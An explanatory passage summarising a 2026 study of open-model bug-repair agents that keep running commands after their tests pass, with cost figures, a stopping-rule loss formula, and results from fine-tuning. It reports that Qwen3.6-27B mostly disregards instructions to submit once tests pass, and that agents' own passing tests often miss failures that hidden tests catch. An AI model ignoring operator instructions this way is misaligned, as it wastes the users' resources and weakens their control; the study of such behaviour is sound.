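In those tasks, the agent is finished once the named test has run, but an agent repairing a bug has to judge whether its own tests are convincing. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 repair runs by eight open models and used hidden tests to score the code at intermediate points.

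After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands. The work after that point accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one agent framework and 66% in another. In the first framework, 80–87% of these runs ended with the same code they had when the test first passed. Yet a passing test was weak evidence that the code was correct, since the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed.

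Yang and colleagues examined a simple rule, which is to stop once the tests have passed twice on the same code. The share of tasks lost by stopping is

*r* × *u* × *δ*,

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those that would later have changed their code, and *δ* is how many more of these changes would have repaired the code than broken it, as a share. If the rule stops 80% of runs, 40% of those would have changed their code, and *δ* is 0.08, stopping loses 2.6 percentage points.

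The loss from stopping early therefore depends on what the agent would have done next. It was 0.3 points in the first framework, where 10% of the stopped runs would have changed their code, and 2.8 points in the second, where 40% would have. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more code than they repaired, so stopping early raised the success rate by 0.9 points.

Instructions did little to make Qwen3.6-27B stop. Cost fell by only 8.4% when it was told to submit once the relevant tests passed. When asked after its first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in 6–7% of cases. The code was already correct in 61–72% of the cases where the model carried on.

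Training worked better. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own runs, using examples of stopping where the rule would stop and continuing before then. Across six repetitions, this cut costs by 30% and lowered the success rate by an average of 1.2 percentage points, with changes ranging from −3.1 to +1.2. The choice of stopping points mattered here too, since a model trained to stop at random points solved only 2.2% of tasks.

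Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on the value of a repair. Suppose an attempt costs $1. Training saves 30 cents per attempt and, if the average loss is real, reduces repairs by 0.012 per attempt. That is $25 saved for each repair lost, so a company that values a working repair at more than $25 is better off letting the agent keep checking.
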